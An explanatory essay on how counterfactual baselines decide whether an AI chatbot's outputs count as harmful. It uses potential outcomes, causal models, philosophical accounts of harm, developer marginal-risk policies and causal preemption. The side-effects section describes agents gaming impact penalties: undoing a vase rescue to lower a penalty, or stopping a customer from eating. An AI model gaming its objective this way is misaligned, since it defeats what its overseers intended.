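# Counterfactual baselines in judging AI outputs by their consequences

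## What a counterfactual baseline is and why it cannot be observed

A counterfactual baseline is the outcome that would have followed if an AI system had produced a different output in the same situation. An output here is anything a system produces on one occasion, such as a message, a decision or an action. Anyone who judges AI outputs by their consequences needs a baseline, because calling an output harmful or helpful means comparing what happened after it with what would have happened after a different one. Most of the tools for making this comparison are older than AI and come from statistics, philosophy and law, where they were used to judge such things as crop varieties, drugs and drivers' mistakes.

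Suppose a user, Ruth, has had chest pain since lunch and rates it 6 out of 10. She describes it to a chatbot, which tells her to rest. The next morning the pain is at 8. Ruth may have a heart problem that a hospital could have treated that evening, in which case the advice did her serious harm. She may have early shingles, which would have hurt more on the second day whatever anyone told her. Or resting may have been the better choice, because a night in a waiting room would have left her at 9. The output and the outcome are the same in all three cases, which differ only in how Ruth would have fared after a different answer. A good outcome is just as ambiguous, since a user can recover despite bad advice.

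### Potential outcomes

Statisticians call the possibilities potential outcomes. Y(rest) is Ruth's pain the next morning if the chatbot tells her to rest, and Y(care) is her pain if it tells her to seek urgent care. The table gives both numbers for Ruth and three other users with the same complaint. The numbers are invented, and in reality no one could observe the ones in brackets.

| User | Actual answer | Y(rest) | Y(care) | Effect of "rest" relative to "urgent care" |
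|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | rest | 8 | (8) | 0 |
| Omar | rest | 2 | (3) | −1 |
| Lena | urgent care | (9) | 2 | +7 |
| Piet | urgent care | (3) | 5 | −2 |
| Mean | | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1 |

Half of the eight outcomes cannot be observed. Each effect in the last column depends on both numbers in its row, so nobody can observe any of the effects either. On these figures, the answer did Ruth no harm, because her counterfactual baseline is also 8. The choice of answer mattered most for Lena, who got the other answer and has no reason to complain.

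The idea goes back to a 1923 Polish paper on crop trials by Jerzy Neyman, *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (English translation 1990, under the name Splawa-Neyman). Neyman gave every plot of a field an "unknown potential yield" for every variety that a farmer might sow there. He pictured one urn per variety, containing one ball per plot, marked with that variety's yield on that plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes the balls for that plot disappear from all the others. The table above has the same structure, with users in place of plots and answers in place of varieties.

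Neyman had only experiments in mind. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, argued that carefully controlled data from outside experiments could also be used to estimate causal effects, and that in many cases researchers would have to rely on such data. But in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin recalls Neyman telling him at Berkeley that he did not, in some sense, believe in statistical inference about causes without randomisation.

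*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this difficulty the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland emphasized "observe" because assumptions can sometimes stand in for the missing outcome. A person who flicks a light switch can reasonably think they know what the room looks like both ways. They are assuming that the room will respond the same way a minute later and that the first flick left no trace. Ruth can't make that assumption, because a night of untreated pain changes the body she would then take to the hospital. Laboratory scientists can instead prepare two samples so alike that one can stand in for the other. For Ruth, that would mean finding a second person whose chest pain had the same cause, and she doesn't know the cause of hers.

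### What random assignment recovers

The individual effect is the difference between the two potential outcomes for one person. The average treatment effect is the mean of those differences over a group, here +1: across the four users, "rest" leads to one more point of pain than "urgent care". Holland's statistical way out of the problem rests on a piece of arithmetic. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means:

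mean of (Y(rest) − Y(care)) = mean of Y(rest) − mean of Y(care)

The right-hand side needs only the two column means, and different people can supply them.

Random assignment lets us estimate the average effect by comparing two groups. Suppose an experimenter randomly picks two of the four users to receive "rest" and gives the others "urgent care". There are six possible splits. The one in the table yields means of 5 and 3.5, a difference of 1.5, and the other five yield differences of 4.5, 3, 0.5, −1 and −2.5. Any single split could be badly misleading, but the average of all six differences is exactly 1, the true average effect. With thousands of users, a single split would almost always give a difference close to the true effect. Without random assignment, there is no such guarantee. If a chatbot sends the worst-sounding cases to hospital, its records will show people doing worse after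 "urgent care", even if the advice helped every one of them.

The experimenter still learns nothing about the individual rows. The same eight numbers in the table could be paired differently, so that 9 under "rest" goes with 8 under "urgent care", 8 goes with 5, 3 with 3, and 2 with 2. The column means don't change, so the average effect is still +1, but the number of users better off resting falls from two of the four to none. Ruth's baseline drops from 8 to 5, so the answer now leaves her three points worse off. A trial of any size would give the same results under either pairing, because each participant contributes to only one column. Neyman faced the same problem. His formula for the error in comparing two varieties included the correlation between their yields on the same plot, and since he had no direct way to estimate it, he advised setting it to 1.

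Averages can therefore hide a good deal. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, sets its readers the exercise of building a case in which a treatment has a positive average effect and yet benefits fewer than half of the units. The first pairing is such a case: "urgent care" lowers pain by a point on average and helps one user in four. For somebody who wants to know about Ruth in particular, Holland warned, the average may be irrelevant however carefully one estimates it. (Trial data can still put limits on the answer for one user, as a later section explains.)

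The table also depends on two assumptions. One is consistency, which means that when the chatbot gives an answer, the outcome that follows is the potential outcome listed under that answer. For this to hold, each column must represent one well-defined treatment. "Rest" and "rest, but call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm" are different treatments, and a study that records both as "rest" has no single Y(rest) to estimate. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the effect of obesity on heart disease as the classic example of an ill-defined treatment.

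The other assumption is no interference, which means that each user's outcome depends only on the answer that user received. Vaccines are the usual counterexample, since one person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. Similarly, if a chatbot sends thousands of people to the same emergency department, the queue gets longer, and Y(care) for Ruth then depends on what the chatbot told everybody else. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that without this assumption, two treatments and N units give every unit 2 to the power N potential outcomes, which is sixteen for each of the four users here.

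### Computing a counterfactual

A question about Ruth differs in kind from a question about users like Ruth because the answer has to take into account what happened to her. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet in which you are offered $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads rather than tails doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But since you guessed heads and lost, we know the coin landed tails, and guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

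A structural causal model represents counterfactuals with a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives its variable's value as a function of other variables and of background factors outside the model. In the chest-pain case, one equation gives Ruth's condition and her message, a second gives the chatbot's answer from the message and some randomness, and a third gives the next morning's pain from the condition, the answer and everything else that affects it. To represent a different answer, the analyst replaces the second equation with the new answer and leaves the others unchanged. This assumes that changing the answer doesn't alter the other equations. Wang and colleagues note that this assumption can fail, for instance when a treatment alters how people report their symptoms.

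Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened (abduction), change the one thing (action), and recompute the outcome (prediction). A small model with made-up numbers shows how they work. Of every ten users who report this kind of pain, one has a heart problem that worsens with rest and improves with urgent care, two have something that worsens either way, and seven have a strained muscle that improves either way. The chatbot's answer doesn't depend on which of these the user has. Telling everyone to rest would make 30% worse by morning, and sending everyone to urgent care would make 20% worse, an average difference of ten percentage points.

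Ruth rested and got worse. In the abduction step, this outcome rules out a strained muscle. That leaves three in ten users, one of whom has the treatable heart problem, so Ruth's chance of having it is now one in three. The action step replaces the answer she was given with "seek urgent care". The prediction step runs the equations again, and in one case out of three she does not get worse. The estimate for Ruth is more than three times the average difference, only because the abduction step used what happened to her.

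It is also only as reliable as the model. Suppose instead that three users in ten have the treatable heart problem, two have a condition that urgent care worsens and rest relieves, and five are fine either way. The totals are again 30% and 20%, so no trial could distinguish the two models. Yet under the second model, everyone who gets worse after resting has the treatable problem, so urgent care would certainly have spared Ruth. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that answers to counterfactual questions "strongly depend on the specifics" of the model, including its treatment of background noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves more generally that data about interventions almost never settle counterfactual questions, just as passive observation almost never settles questions about interventions.

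### Rerunning the chatbot and rerunning the user

The background conditions for the chatbot's part of Ruth's story are recorded, or could be. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random. One way to pick is to add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and take the token with the highest total. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at every step. They can then change part of the text and regenerate the rest with the same random numbers, using almost no extra computation. In their example, the generated text gives blue as the model's favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. When they change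 "blue" to "purple" and reuse the random numbers, the next sentence becomes "It is the color of lavender." With new random numbers, the text turns to small talk instead.

The noise doesn't have to be saved in advance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) presents a method for inferring it from a finished text. The result depends partly on convention, because samplers that produce identical probabilities can produce different counterfactual texts. Chatzi and colleagues chose the Gumbel version partly because it favours staying close to the original. Still, an operator with the right records can work out what the chatbot would have told Ruth if she had mentioned a numb left arm. An operator who only wants some alternative answer can ask the model again.

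None of this shows what would have happened to Ruth the next morning. We have no saved state from which to replay how her arteries would have behaved, how she would have slept, or whether her brother would have driven her to hospital.

Research on self-driving cars shows how evidence of what actually happened can improve a counterfactual prediction. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate video of what a car's camera would have recorded had the car moved differently. Each real drive happens under only one action, so there is no recording of the alternative to check against. They therefore used a simulator in which they could run the same world twice. In one episode a red car pulls out of a side street. It would have done so even if the test car had sped up, but a model that saw only the lead-up and the new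 action produced a plausible video without it. Predicting Ruth's alternative night from her message alone risks the same mistake, because the prediction would describe a typical user who sends that message and ignore what her own night revealed. When the researchers gave the models footage of what had actually happened, the generated videos matched the simulated alternative substantially better. But the test looked only a short way ahead, and the other road users followed a fixed script, unlike people who get different medical advice and those around them.

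Counterfactuals are also harder to estimate over longer periods. In *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026) computed counterfactuals for standard chaotic systems whose equations they knew. With a little measurement noise or slightly wrong parameters, their estimates of the system's actual path could stay accurate while their estimates of the counterfactual path were badly wrong, so a good fit to the record did not show that the counterfactual was right. It is unclear whether a human body behaves this way over one night, and Aalaila and colleagues acknowledge that chaos is hard to establish in real systems. Unlike for the systems they studied, though, nobody has the equations for Ruth's body.

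### Three questions about one answer

"Did the chatbot's answer harm Ruth?" combines three separate questions. One is what to compare the answer with. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and the choice of comparison can determine whether the answer counts as harmful. Compared with "seek urgent care", the answer may have left Ruth untreated for a night when treatment could have helped, but compared with "see your doctor this week", it probably changed nothing by morning. The next section discusses how to choose the alternative.

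Another is how large the difference is, for Ruth or on average, and in what units. Trials speak to the average.

The last question is whether the answer caused Ruth to get worse. Holland deliberately set such questions aside because he wanted to measure the effects of causes, not trace the causes of effects. The simplest test is the but-for test, under which the answer caused the outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This test breaks down when a second cause would have done the same damage. In the table, Ruth's pain reaches 8 either way, so the answer did not cause her decline by this test, even though "rest" is the worse advice on average. Outside the table, we have only probabilities. As Pearl describes tort law, courts award damages if it is more probable than not that the damage would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. The two models above fit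 the same trial data, but this probability is one in three under the first, so Ruth loses her case, and 100% under the second, so she wins.

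## Choosing the output to compare with

Ruth's answer looks harmful compared with "seek urgent care" but not compared with "see your doctor this week", so calling it harmful requires choosing an alternative to compare it with. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most popular philosophical theory of harm, an act harms a person if she would have been better off on balance had the agent not done it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. This doesn't settle which alternative to use, because a chatbot that doesn't give one answer could give many others, or none.

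Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, discusses three readings of "had the agent not done it". In the first, the agent does nothing. In the second, the agent isn't there at all. In the third, the world differs as little as possible from ours apart from the missing act. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, builds the third reading into a formal statement of the account. For a chatbot, the three readings correspond to a refusal, a world where the user has to look elsewhere, and another response sampled from the same model.

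That last reading works badly for language models. The model picks its words partly at random, so the smallest change that removes one exact answer usually produces the same advice in different words, and the user ends up no better off. Almost nothing a model writes would then count as harmful. Eggleston rejects this reading because of a similar problem with people. In his example, a violent coach chokes someone, and only his anger-management classes keep him from doing something worse. The closest world without the choking contains the worse assault, so the choking counts as a benefit. Eggleston defends the other two readings equally. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that a speaker would still need to know which of the two to use.

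### One answer against six baselines

Suppose Nadia has $10,000 in a current account that pays no interest, and owes $8,000 on a credit card that charges 25% a year. She asks a chatbot what to do with her savings. It tells her to move them to an account that pays 4% and doesn't ask about debts. She takes the advice. To keep the sums simple, suppose she also pays nothing off the card. A year later she has $10,400 and owes $10,000, so her net worth is $400. The table compares that figure with six baselines, using invented numbers.

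| Baseline | What happens | Net worth | Verdict on the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The money stays where it is | $0 | Benefit of $400 |
| What she would have found elsewhere | Her brother recommends a cryptocurrency, which falls 30% | −$3,000 | Benefit of $3,400 |
| Previous model | It gives the same advice | $400 | No effect |
| Competent professional | She pays off the card and saves the rest at 4% | $2,080 | Harm of $1,680 |
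| Best available answer, in hindsight | She buys a fund that rises 50% | $5,000 | Harm of $4,600 |
| Before the conversation | Her position on the day she asked | $2,000 | Harm of $1,600 |

Refusal is a strong candidate for the default output. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, argues that a baseline should be neutral, because an act can improve on a terrible alternative and still be terrible. On his account, an act harms someone if they would have fared better had the agent left them alone. Medicine often uses this kind of baseline too, and Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) note in *Counterfactual harm* that we may naturally compare a drug with a placebo.

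Refusal is a low baseline, because an output can easily do better. Eggleston discusses a case from Norcross in which a victim will suffer agony unless someone presses one of a hundred buttons. One button would prevent all the pain, but the agent presses the one that makes the smallest difference. Norcross thinks this clearly harms the victim. Eggleston accepts that it is a benefit, but adds that we can still think the agent is a monster. Nadia's chatbot did something similar but less severe, since one sentence about the card would have saved her far more than $400.

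Comparing an answer with a refusal also judges everything in the answer together, so a good tip about interest rates could hide the harm from a bad one about tax. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that Immerman's account fails when an agent performs several actions at once, and a chatbot's answer often contains several pieces of advice. A refusal also has its own effects, since it may send Nadia to her brother.

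What Nadia would otherwise have found is the right comparison for judging whether people are better off having the chatbot at all, but it is a poor standard for judging the answer itself, because her brother's bad judgment makes the answer look better. By this standard, the same mediocre answer does the most good for users with the worst alternatives, so a developer could give its weakest product to people who have no doctor or financial adviser and still report large benefits.

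The previous model is the easiest baseline to measure because a developer can put the same question to both versions, and on release day the developer may actually be choosing between the two. But the comparison misses any mistake that both models make. It also misses slow decline. If each of ten releases were 1% worse than the last, each comparison would show a negligible harm, but the final model would be almost 10% worse than the original.

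Of the possible baselines, a competent professional's answer comes closest to what many users think they are getting. Richens and colleagues call standard clinical policy the natural baseline for judging whether a medical decision was negligent. But people can meet a professional standard and still do harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a doctor who prescribes a medication to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the baseline is the standard prescription, the doctor's action is compared with itself, and the calculated harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that someone asking whether the drug did harm should compare it with no treatment. That seems right to me as a defence of the calculation, but it means that we can't use a single baseline to judge both whether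 the doctor was negligent and whether the drug hurt the patient.

Comparing an output with the best available answer shows how much room there was for improvement, but by that standard nearly every output counts as harmful. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott (2015) discusses a person who lives happily in one country and would have been happier still in another. Northcott accepts that the person is harmed relative to that contrast, but only some conversations make the contrast relevant. The standard is even less suitable when the best answer is identified with hindsight. Nobody would blame a chatbot for failing to name the fund that happened to rise 50%, and advice to put everything into it would have been reckless at the time.

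Nadia's position before the conversation is the only baseline of the six that anyone can observe, but other things change in the meantime. Immerman gives the example of a patient who keeps getting worse after a treatment, but more slowly than without it. Nadia's $1,600 loss has the same problem, since it is card interest she would also have owed after a refusal. One fix is to count only declines that the act caused, and *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a historical baseline within a causal account of this general kind. Immerman objects that if I push you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee, I have caused you to be worse off than before, even though I saved your life.

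### Harming and failing to benefit

Whether a chatbot can do harm by withholding help also depends on whether its output is compared with a refusal or with a professional's answer. In an example philosophers use, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides against it. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle the case by making "no gift" the default. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default becomes handing over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, they hold that a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms the patient, while a bystander with no duty of care only fails to benefit the patient.

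A free general-purpose chatbot that declines a tax question looks more like the bystander, and a tax assistant the user has paid for looks more like the clerk. Many products fall in between. Which side they fall on may matter less than it seems, because harm isn't the only ground for complaint. Immerman suggests that neglecting a pet might be very wrong without being a harm, and one could take the same view of a chatbot that ignores signs of an emergency.

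### A formula for harm

The comparisons so far assume that there is a fact about what would have happened. Adam Wingårdh disputes this in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), arguing that in most standard cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. One response is to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of looking for a single alternative world.

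Richens and colleagues do this with a structural causal model. For discrete outcomes, their formula for the harm done by an output is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over y\*

Here a is the actual output, x the context, y the outcome and ā the default output. U measures how good the result is for the user. The probability term is the chance, given what actually happened, that the default would have led to outcome y\*. The "max" drops the cases where the default would have been no better. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

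To apply this to Ruth, we score a night 1 if she doesn't get worse and 0 if she does, with "seek urgent care" as the default. Under the first model in the previous section, there was a one-in-three chance that urgent care would have spared her, so the harm is 1/3. Under the second model, the harm is 1. If the default is "rest" instead, the harm is 0 under both models.

Averaging over outcomes gives the expected harm and benefit of an output before anyone receives it. Richens and colleagues prove that the two add up in a simple way:

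expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit − expected harm

Relative to urgent care, "rest" has an expected benefit of 0 and an expected harm of 0.1 under the first model. Under the second, the figures are 0.2 and 0.3. Benefit minus harm is −0.1 under both models, and a trial measures only that difference.

A system that maximises expected utility makes the same choice under either model, because it will accept any amount of harm for a slightly larger benefit. Richens and colleagues propose a harm-averse objective, V = U − λh, where λ sets the extra weight on harm, h. Suppose the default is now "rest" and the chatbot could recommend "urgent care" instead. Under the first model, urgent care helps one user in ten and harms nobody, so a harm-averse chatbot recommends it whatever the value of λ. Under the second, it helps three in ten and harms two, so the chatbot tells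 everyone to rest once λ exceeds 0.5.

The default therefore affects both what such a system does and how we describe it afterwards. It has no effect on the objective when λ is zero, but when λ is above zero it has an advantage over every other output, because its harm relative to itself is always zero. A developer who trained a harm-averse chatbot with refusal as the default should expect more refusals.

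Reducing expected harm can require only a small loss of average benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole based on trial data, with no drug as the default. Choosing a dose somewhat below the one with the largest average effect reduced that effect by 2% and the expected harm by 90%.

Their "assistant paradox" shows how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by anything up to 20, cancel the investment and return her $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance, never makes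 the clever trade. It increases the stake if its risk aversion is low and cancels the investment if its risk aversion is above about 0.0031. This assistant penalises market swings that Alice had already accepted as if it had caused them.

If the default is "leave the investment alone", a harm-averse assistant makes the clever trade once λ exceeds about 12. Below that, it still multiplies the stake by 20, so the remedy requires a heavy weight on harm. It also requires the right default. If the default is "cancel the investment", the clever trade counts as harmful whenever the market leaves Alice with less than $80. Under the same formula, the assistant then multiplies the stake by 20 when λ is below about 10.7 and cancels when it is higher. The paradox returns because the assistant never makes the clever trade.

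Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define how much harm a system expects a decision to cause relative to a baseline decision. They find that observing the system's behaviour can only place that estimate within a range.

### Marginal risk

AI developers face the same choice of baseline when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require, often rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could do without it. This baseline makes sense because withholding information that anyone can find with a search engine inconveniences honest users and barely slows down anyone else.

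OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework assesses how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date stops newer AI models from raising the baseline. But the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

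Critics worry that standards will fall across the industry if every developer can justify a release by citing other developers' models. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the chance of some attack from 1% to 5%, and that releasing both is no worse than releasing one. Once either model is out, releasing the other adds no risk. Once both are out, each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, and the chance of an attack stays at 5%.

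OpenAI's framework includes conditions meant to limit a race to the bottom. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a decline in standards but wouldn't set a minimum, since a standard kept slightly above the lowest one falls whenever the lowest one does. A fixed limit on total risk would set a minimum, but if only one company kept to it, that company might lose business without making anyone safer.

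### What research on side effects tried

Between about 2018 and 2020, researchers including Victoria Krakovna and Alexander Turner looked for ways to stop AI agents from causing damage that their instructions didn't mention. One approach was to penalise an agent for changing the world, which meant choosing an unchanged world to compare with.

An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state, the obvious baseline, has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In a sushi restaurant, it might stop a customer from eating the sushi.

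The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Penalizing differences from this baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with the customer, but gives it a reason to undo good work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have smashed without the agent, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

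Turner and his colleagues used a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But the agent also has no reason to clean up after itself. If a robot has left the front door open, doing nothing leaves it open, so closing it counts as a change. If a chatbot were judged this way, the baseline for each new message would include its earlier bad advice, so leaving that advice uncorrected would not count against it.

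### Is the default a moral choice?

Beckers and colleagues think reasonable people can disagree about the default, which in their definition is a level of wellbeing rather than an action. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They also imagine an AI system that is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses an operable brain tumour. The patient's family compares the outcome with what a human would have found, while the hospital considers only what could have happened under its policy of using the system. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether the patient was harmed, even if they agree on every medical fact.

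Norcross goes further and holds that the appropriate alternative depends on the conversation. In an example that Eggleston quotes, a father leaves half his estate to his son, who would have received all of it without a will and deserves none of it. The will counts as a harm to the son in a conversation about his plans for the money, and as a benefit in one about how badly he treated his father. Eggleston objects that a speaker could then truthfully say, "Yesterday I correctly called this a harm, but it wasn't one." Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, avoids having to find the appropriate alternative by stating which alternative is being compared and not claiming that any alternative is the appropriate one.

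Immerman argues against defining the baseline in moral terms. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it from attacking a toddler does what a parent should, but still harms the dog. If the baseline were "what the agent ought to have done", the throw wouldn't count as harming the dog. This is a good argument against making every baseline depend on duty. It doesn't show that doing nothing is the only baseline worth using, and Immerman supports his own requirements partly by asking what makes sense from the perspective of morality.

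The moral view is only partly right. Northcott points out that once we fix the contrast, whether someone was harmed is as objective as the counterfactual itself. Nadia is $400 better off than after a refusal and $1,680 worse off than after a professional's advice, and no moral argument can change either number. Some baselines also fail for non-moral reasons. For example, comparing with her position before the conversation would mean blaming the answer for interest that a refusal wouldn't have prevented. We still have to decide which comparison matters, and that depends on the purpose. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that a situation raises particular questions and that only some alternatives are relevant to them. Whether to offer the chatbot at all depends on what users would do without it. Whether it owed Nadia a warning about her card depends on what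 she was entitled to expect, so choosing the baseline for that question is a moral decision.

A developer who chooses the default after seeing the results can get almost any verdict in Nadia's table. Naming the default beforehand prevents this, and reporting it with the result lets Nadia argue for a different default.

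## Harms that would have happened anyway

Even when everyone agrees on the default output, comparing an answer with it can give a result that nobody believes. Suppose Marta is in hospital after an operation. Her nurse consults two AI assistants from different companies, one for the ward and one for the pharmacy, and will raise her painkiller dose if either recommends it. Both recommend the same dangerous dose at the same moment. The nurse gives it once, and Marta dies. The default output for each assistant is to recommend the usual dose, which both should have done.

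| | Pharmacy assistant: dangerous dose | Pharmacy assistant: usual dose |
|---|---|---|
| **Ward assistant: dangerous dose** | Marta dies | Marta dies |
| **Ward assistant: usual dose** | Marta dies | Marta lives |

Changing either answer alone moves us from the top left cell to a neighbouring one, where Marta still dies. By the but-for test, neither answer caused her death, and on the counterfactual comparative account neither harmed her. Yet she would have lived if both answers had been different. The ward assistant's answer would also have counted as a fatal harm if the pharmacy assistant had been right, so one company's mistake keeps the other's from counting as a harm. Andreas and Günther make the same objection in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, using the example of two rocks that hit a window together. Something must have broken the window,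 but neither throw did according to the but-for test.

### Three kinds of redundancy

Marta's case is an example of overdetermination, in which both causes operate and neither stops the other. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because it is unclear whether to call each event a cause or only the combination. Preemption is a better test because we have no doubt which event was the cause. Paul and Hall build their guide to the subject, *Causation*, around examples like these.

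In early preemption, something cuts off the backup cause before the main cause produces the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, and the other sees her pull the trigger and doesn't fire. The hospital example would be a case of early preemption if the pharmacy assistant were a backup that made a recommendation only when the ward assistant hadn't. The ward assistant would recommend the dangerous dose, and the pharmacy assistant, which would otherwise have recommended the same dose, would make no recommendation.

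Lewis's account in *Causation* (1973) can handle this case. He counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. Once the backup has shut down, Marta's death depends on the ward assistant's message reaching the nurse, and that message depends on the ward assistant's answer. No such chain connects the backup to her death.

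In late preemption, the backup is still on its way when the harm occurs. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Lewis's chain of dependence breaks here, because even if Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have broken the bottle. In the hospital, suppose the ward assistant's recommendation reaches the nurse at 11:30 and Marta is dead by noon. The pharmacy assistant's recommendation arrives at 12:30. If Marta had still been alive, the nurse would have followed it, and Marta would have died at one.

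### Blaming the choice, or the group

One reply is to accept that neither answer harmed Marta and to criticise both as reckless. Neil Feit, who defends the comparative account, has argued that harm should have a smaller role in ethics than philosophers usually give it. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. The reply may be good enough for a developer deciding whether to fix the ward assistant, since the recommendation was just as bad whatever the other company's product did. But it treats a recommendation that killed someone the same as an identical one that no nurse read. It would also leave Marta's family with no claim, because tort law imposes no liability for dangerous conduct, however bad, until it injures someone (Wright 2003, *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*).

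Feit's more ambitious reply is that the two answers harmed Marta together, although neither did so alone. This develops a suggestion by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, compare this to pearls that form a circle when no single pearl does. A group of events can't count as harmful merely because the victim would have been better off without all of them. Otherwise, we could add an irrelevant event, such as a blackbird singing outside the window, and the larger group would count as harmful too. The obvious remedy is to also require that the group contain no smaller group whose absence would have left the victim better off.

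That account gives the right result for Marta, but Carlson and colleagues show that it fails in what seems the clearest case of joint harm. Suppose the ward assistant recommends one drug and the pharmacy assistant another, and the drugs are harmless alone but lethal together. If either recommendation had not been made, Marta would have lived, so each counts as a harm by itself. The pair is then not a smallest group, so the account implies that the two recommendations did not harm her together.

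Feit's own version avoids this by also counting any group made up of harmful groups, but it leads to a contradiction. A man with a headache takes two pills, which cure it but give him mild heartburn. One pill would have cured it without the heartburn, and he would have taken either pill without the other. Each pill therefore left him worse off, so each is a harm and, by Feit's rule, so is the pair. But with neither pill he would still have a terrible headache, so the pair is also a benefit. Since the account concerns overall harm and benefit, the pair can't be both.

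Late preemption raises a more practical problem. Every version that Carlson and colleagues discuss includes a shot fired into a dead body in the harmful group, if that shot would otherwise have killed. The group would also include the pharmacy assistant's 12:30 message, although the patient was already dead when the nurse received it. We therefore can't learn much about what a particular output did from its membership in a harmful group, and we need to know what each output did when the outputs come from different companies. If both assistants ran on one company's model, we could apply the but-for test to the model instead, because fixing it would have changed both answers and saved Marta.

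### A finer outcome, or a visible process

In the late case, we could describe the outcome more precisely, as death at noon instead of simply death. Without the ward assistant's answer, Marta would have died at one, so the death at noon depends on that answer and not on the pharmacy assistant's. Lewis thought this approach was sometimes exactly right. We still say that hanging killed the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly, even though he would have died eventually without it. L. A. Paul proposed a similar general rule, that a cause is something without which the effect would have happened later or not at all.

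Precise descriptions make too many things count as causes, though. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the time and manner of his death, yet few people would say that the dinner killed him. Lewis replied that we can often ignore small differences, or compare their sizes. He also came to define causation in terms of influence, which one event has on another if a range of changes to the first would change the second. If the ward assistant had recommended a slightly different dose, Marta's death would have been different, but the same change to the pharmacy assistant's late message would have made no difference.

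Influence also works when one instruction outranks another. In Lewis's example, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who obey the major whenever the two disagree. The soldiers would act differently if the major's order changed, but not if only the sergeant's did. Groups of AI agents in which one agent's instructions take priority have the same structure. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the sergeant would have had some influence by shouting a different order earlier. Lewis has to exclude that change as too distant from what happened, so he needs some measure of distance.

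Neither version helps much when two answers arrive together and recommend the same thing. And when a finer description, such as a more precise time of death, identifies a cause, it doesn't make the harm any larger. The ward assistant's answer shortened Marta's life by an hour compared with what would otherwise have happened. Someone who thinks it harmed her much more than that needs a different account of harm.

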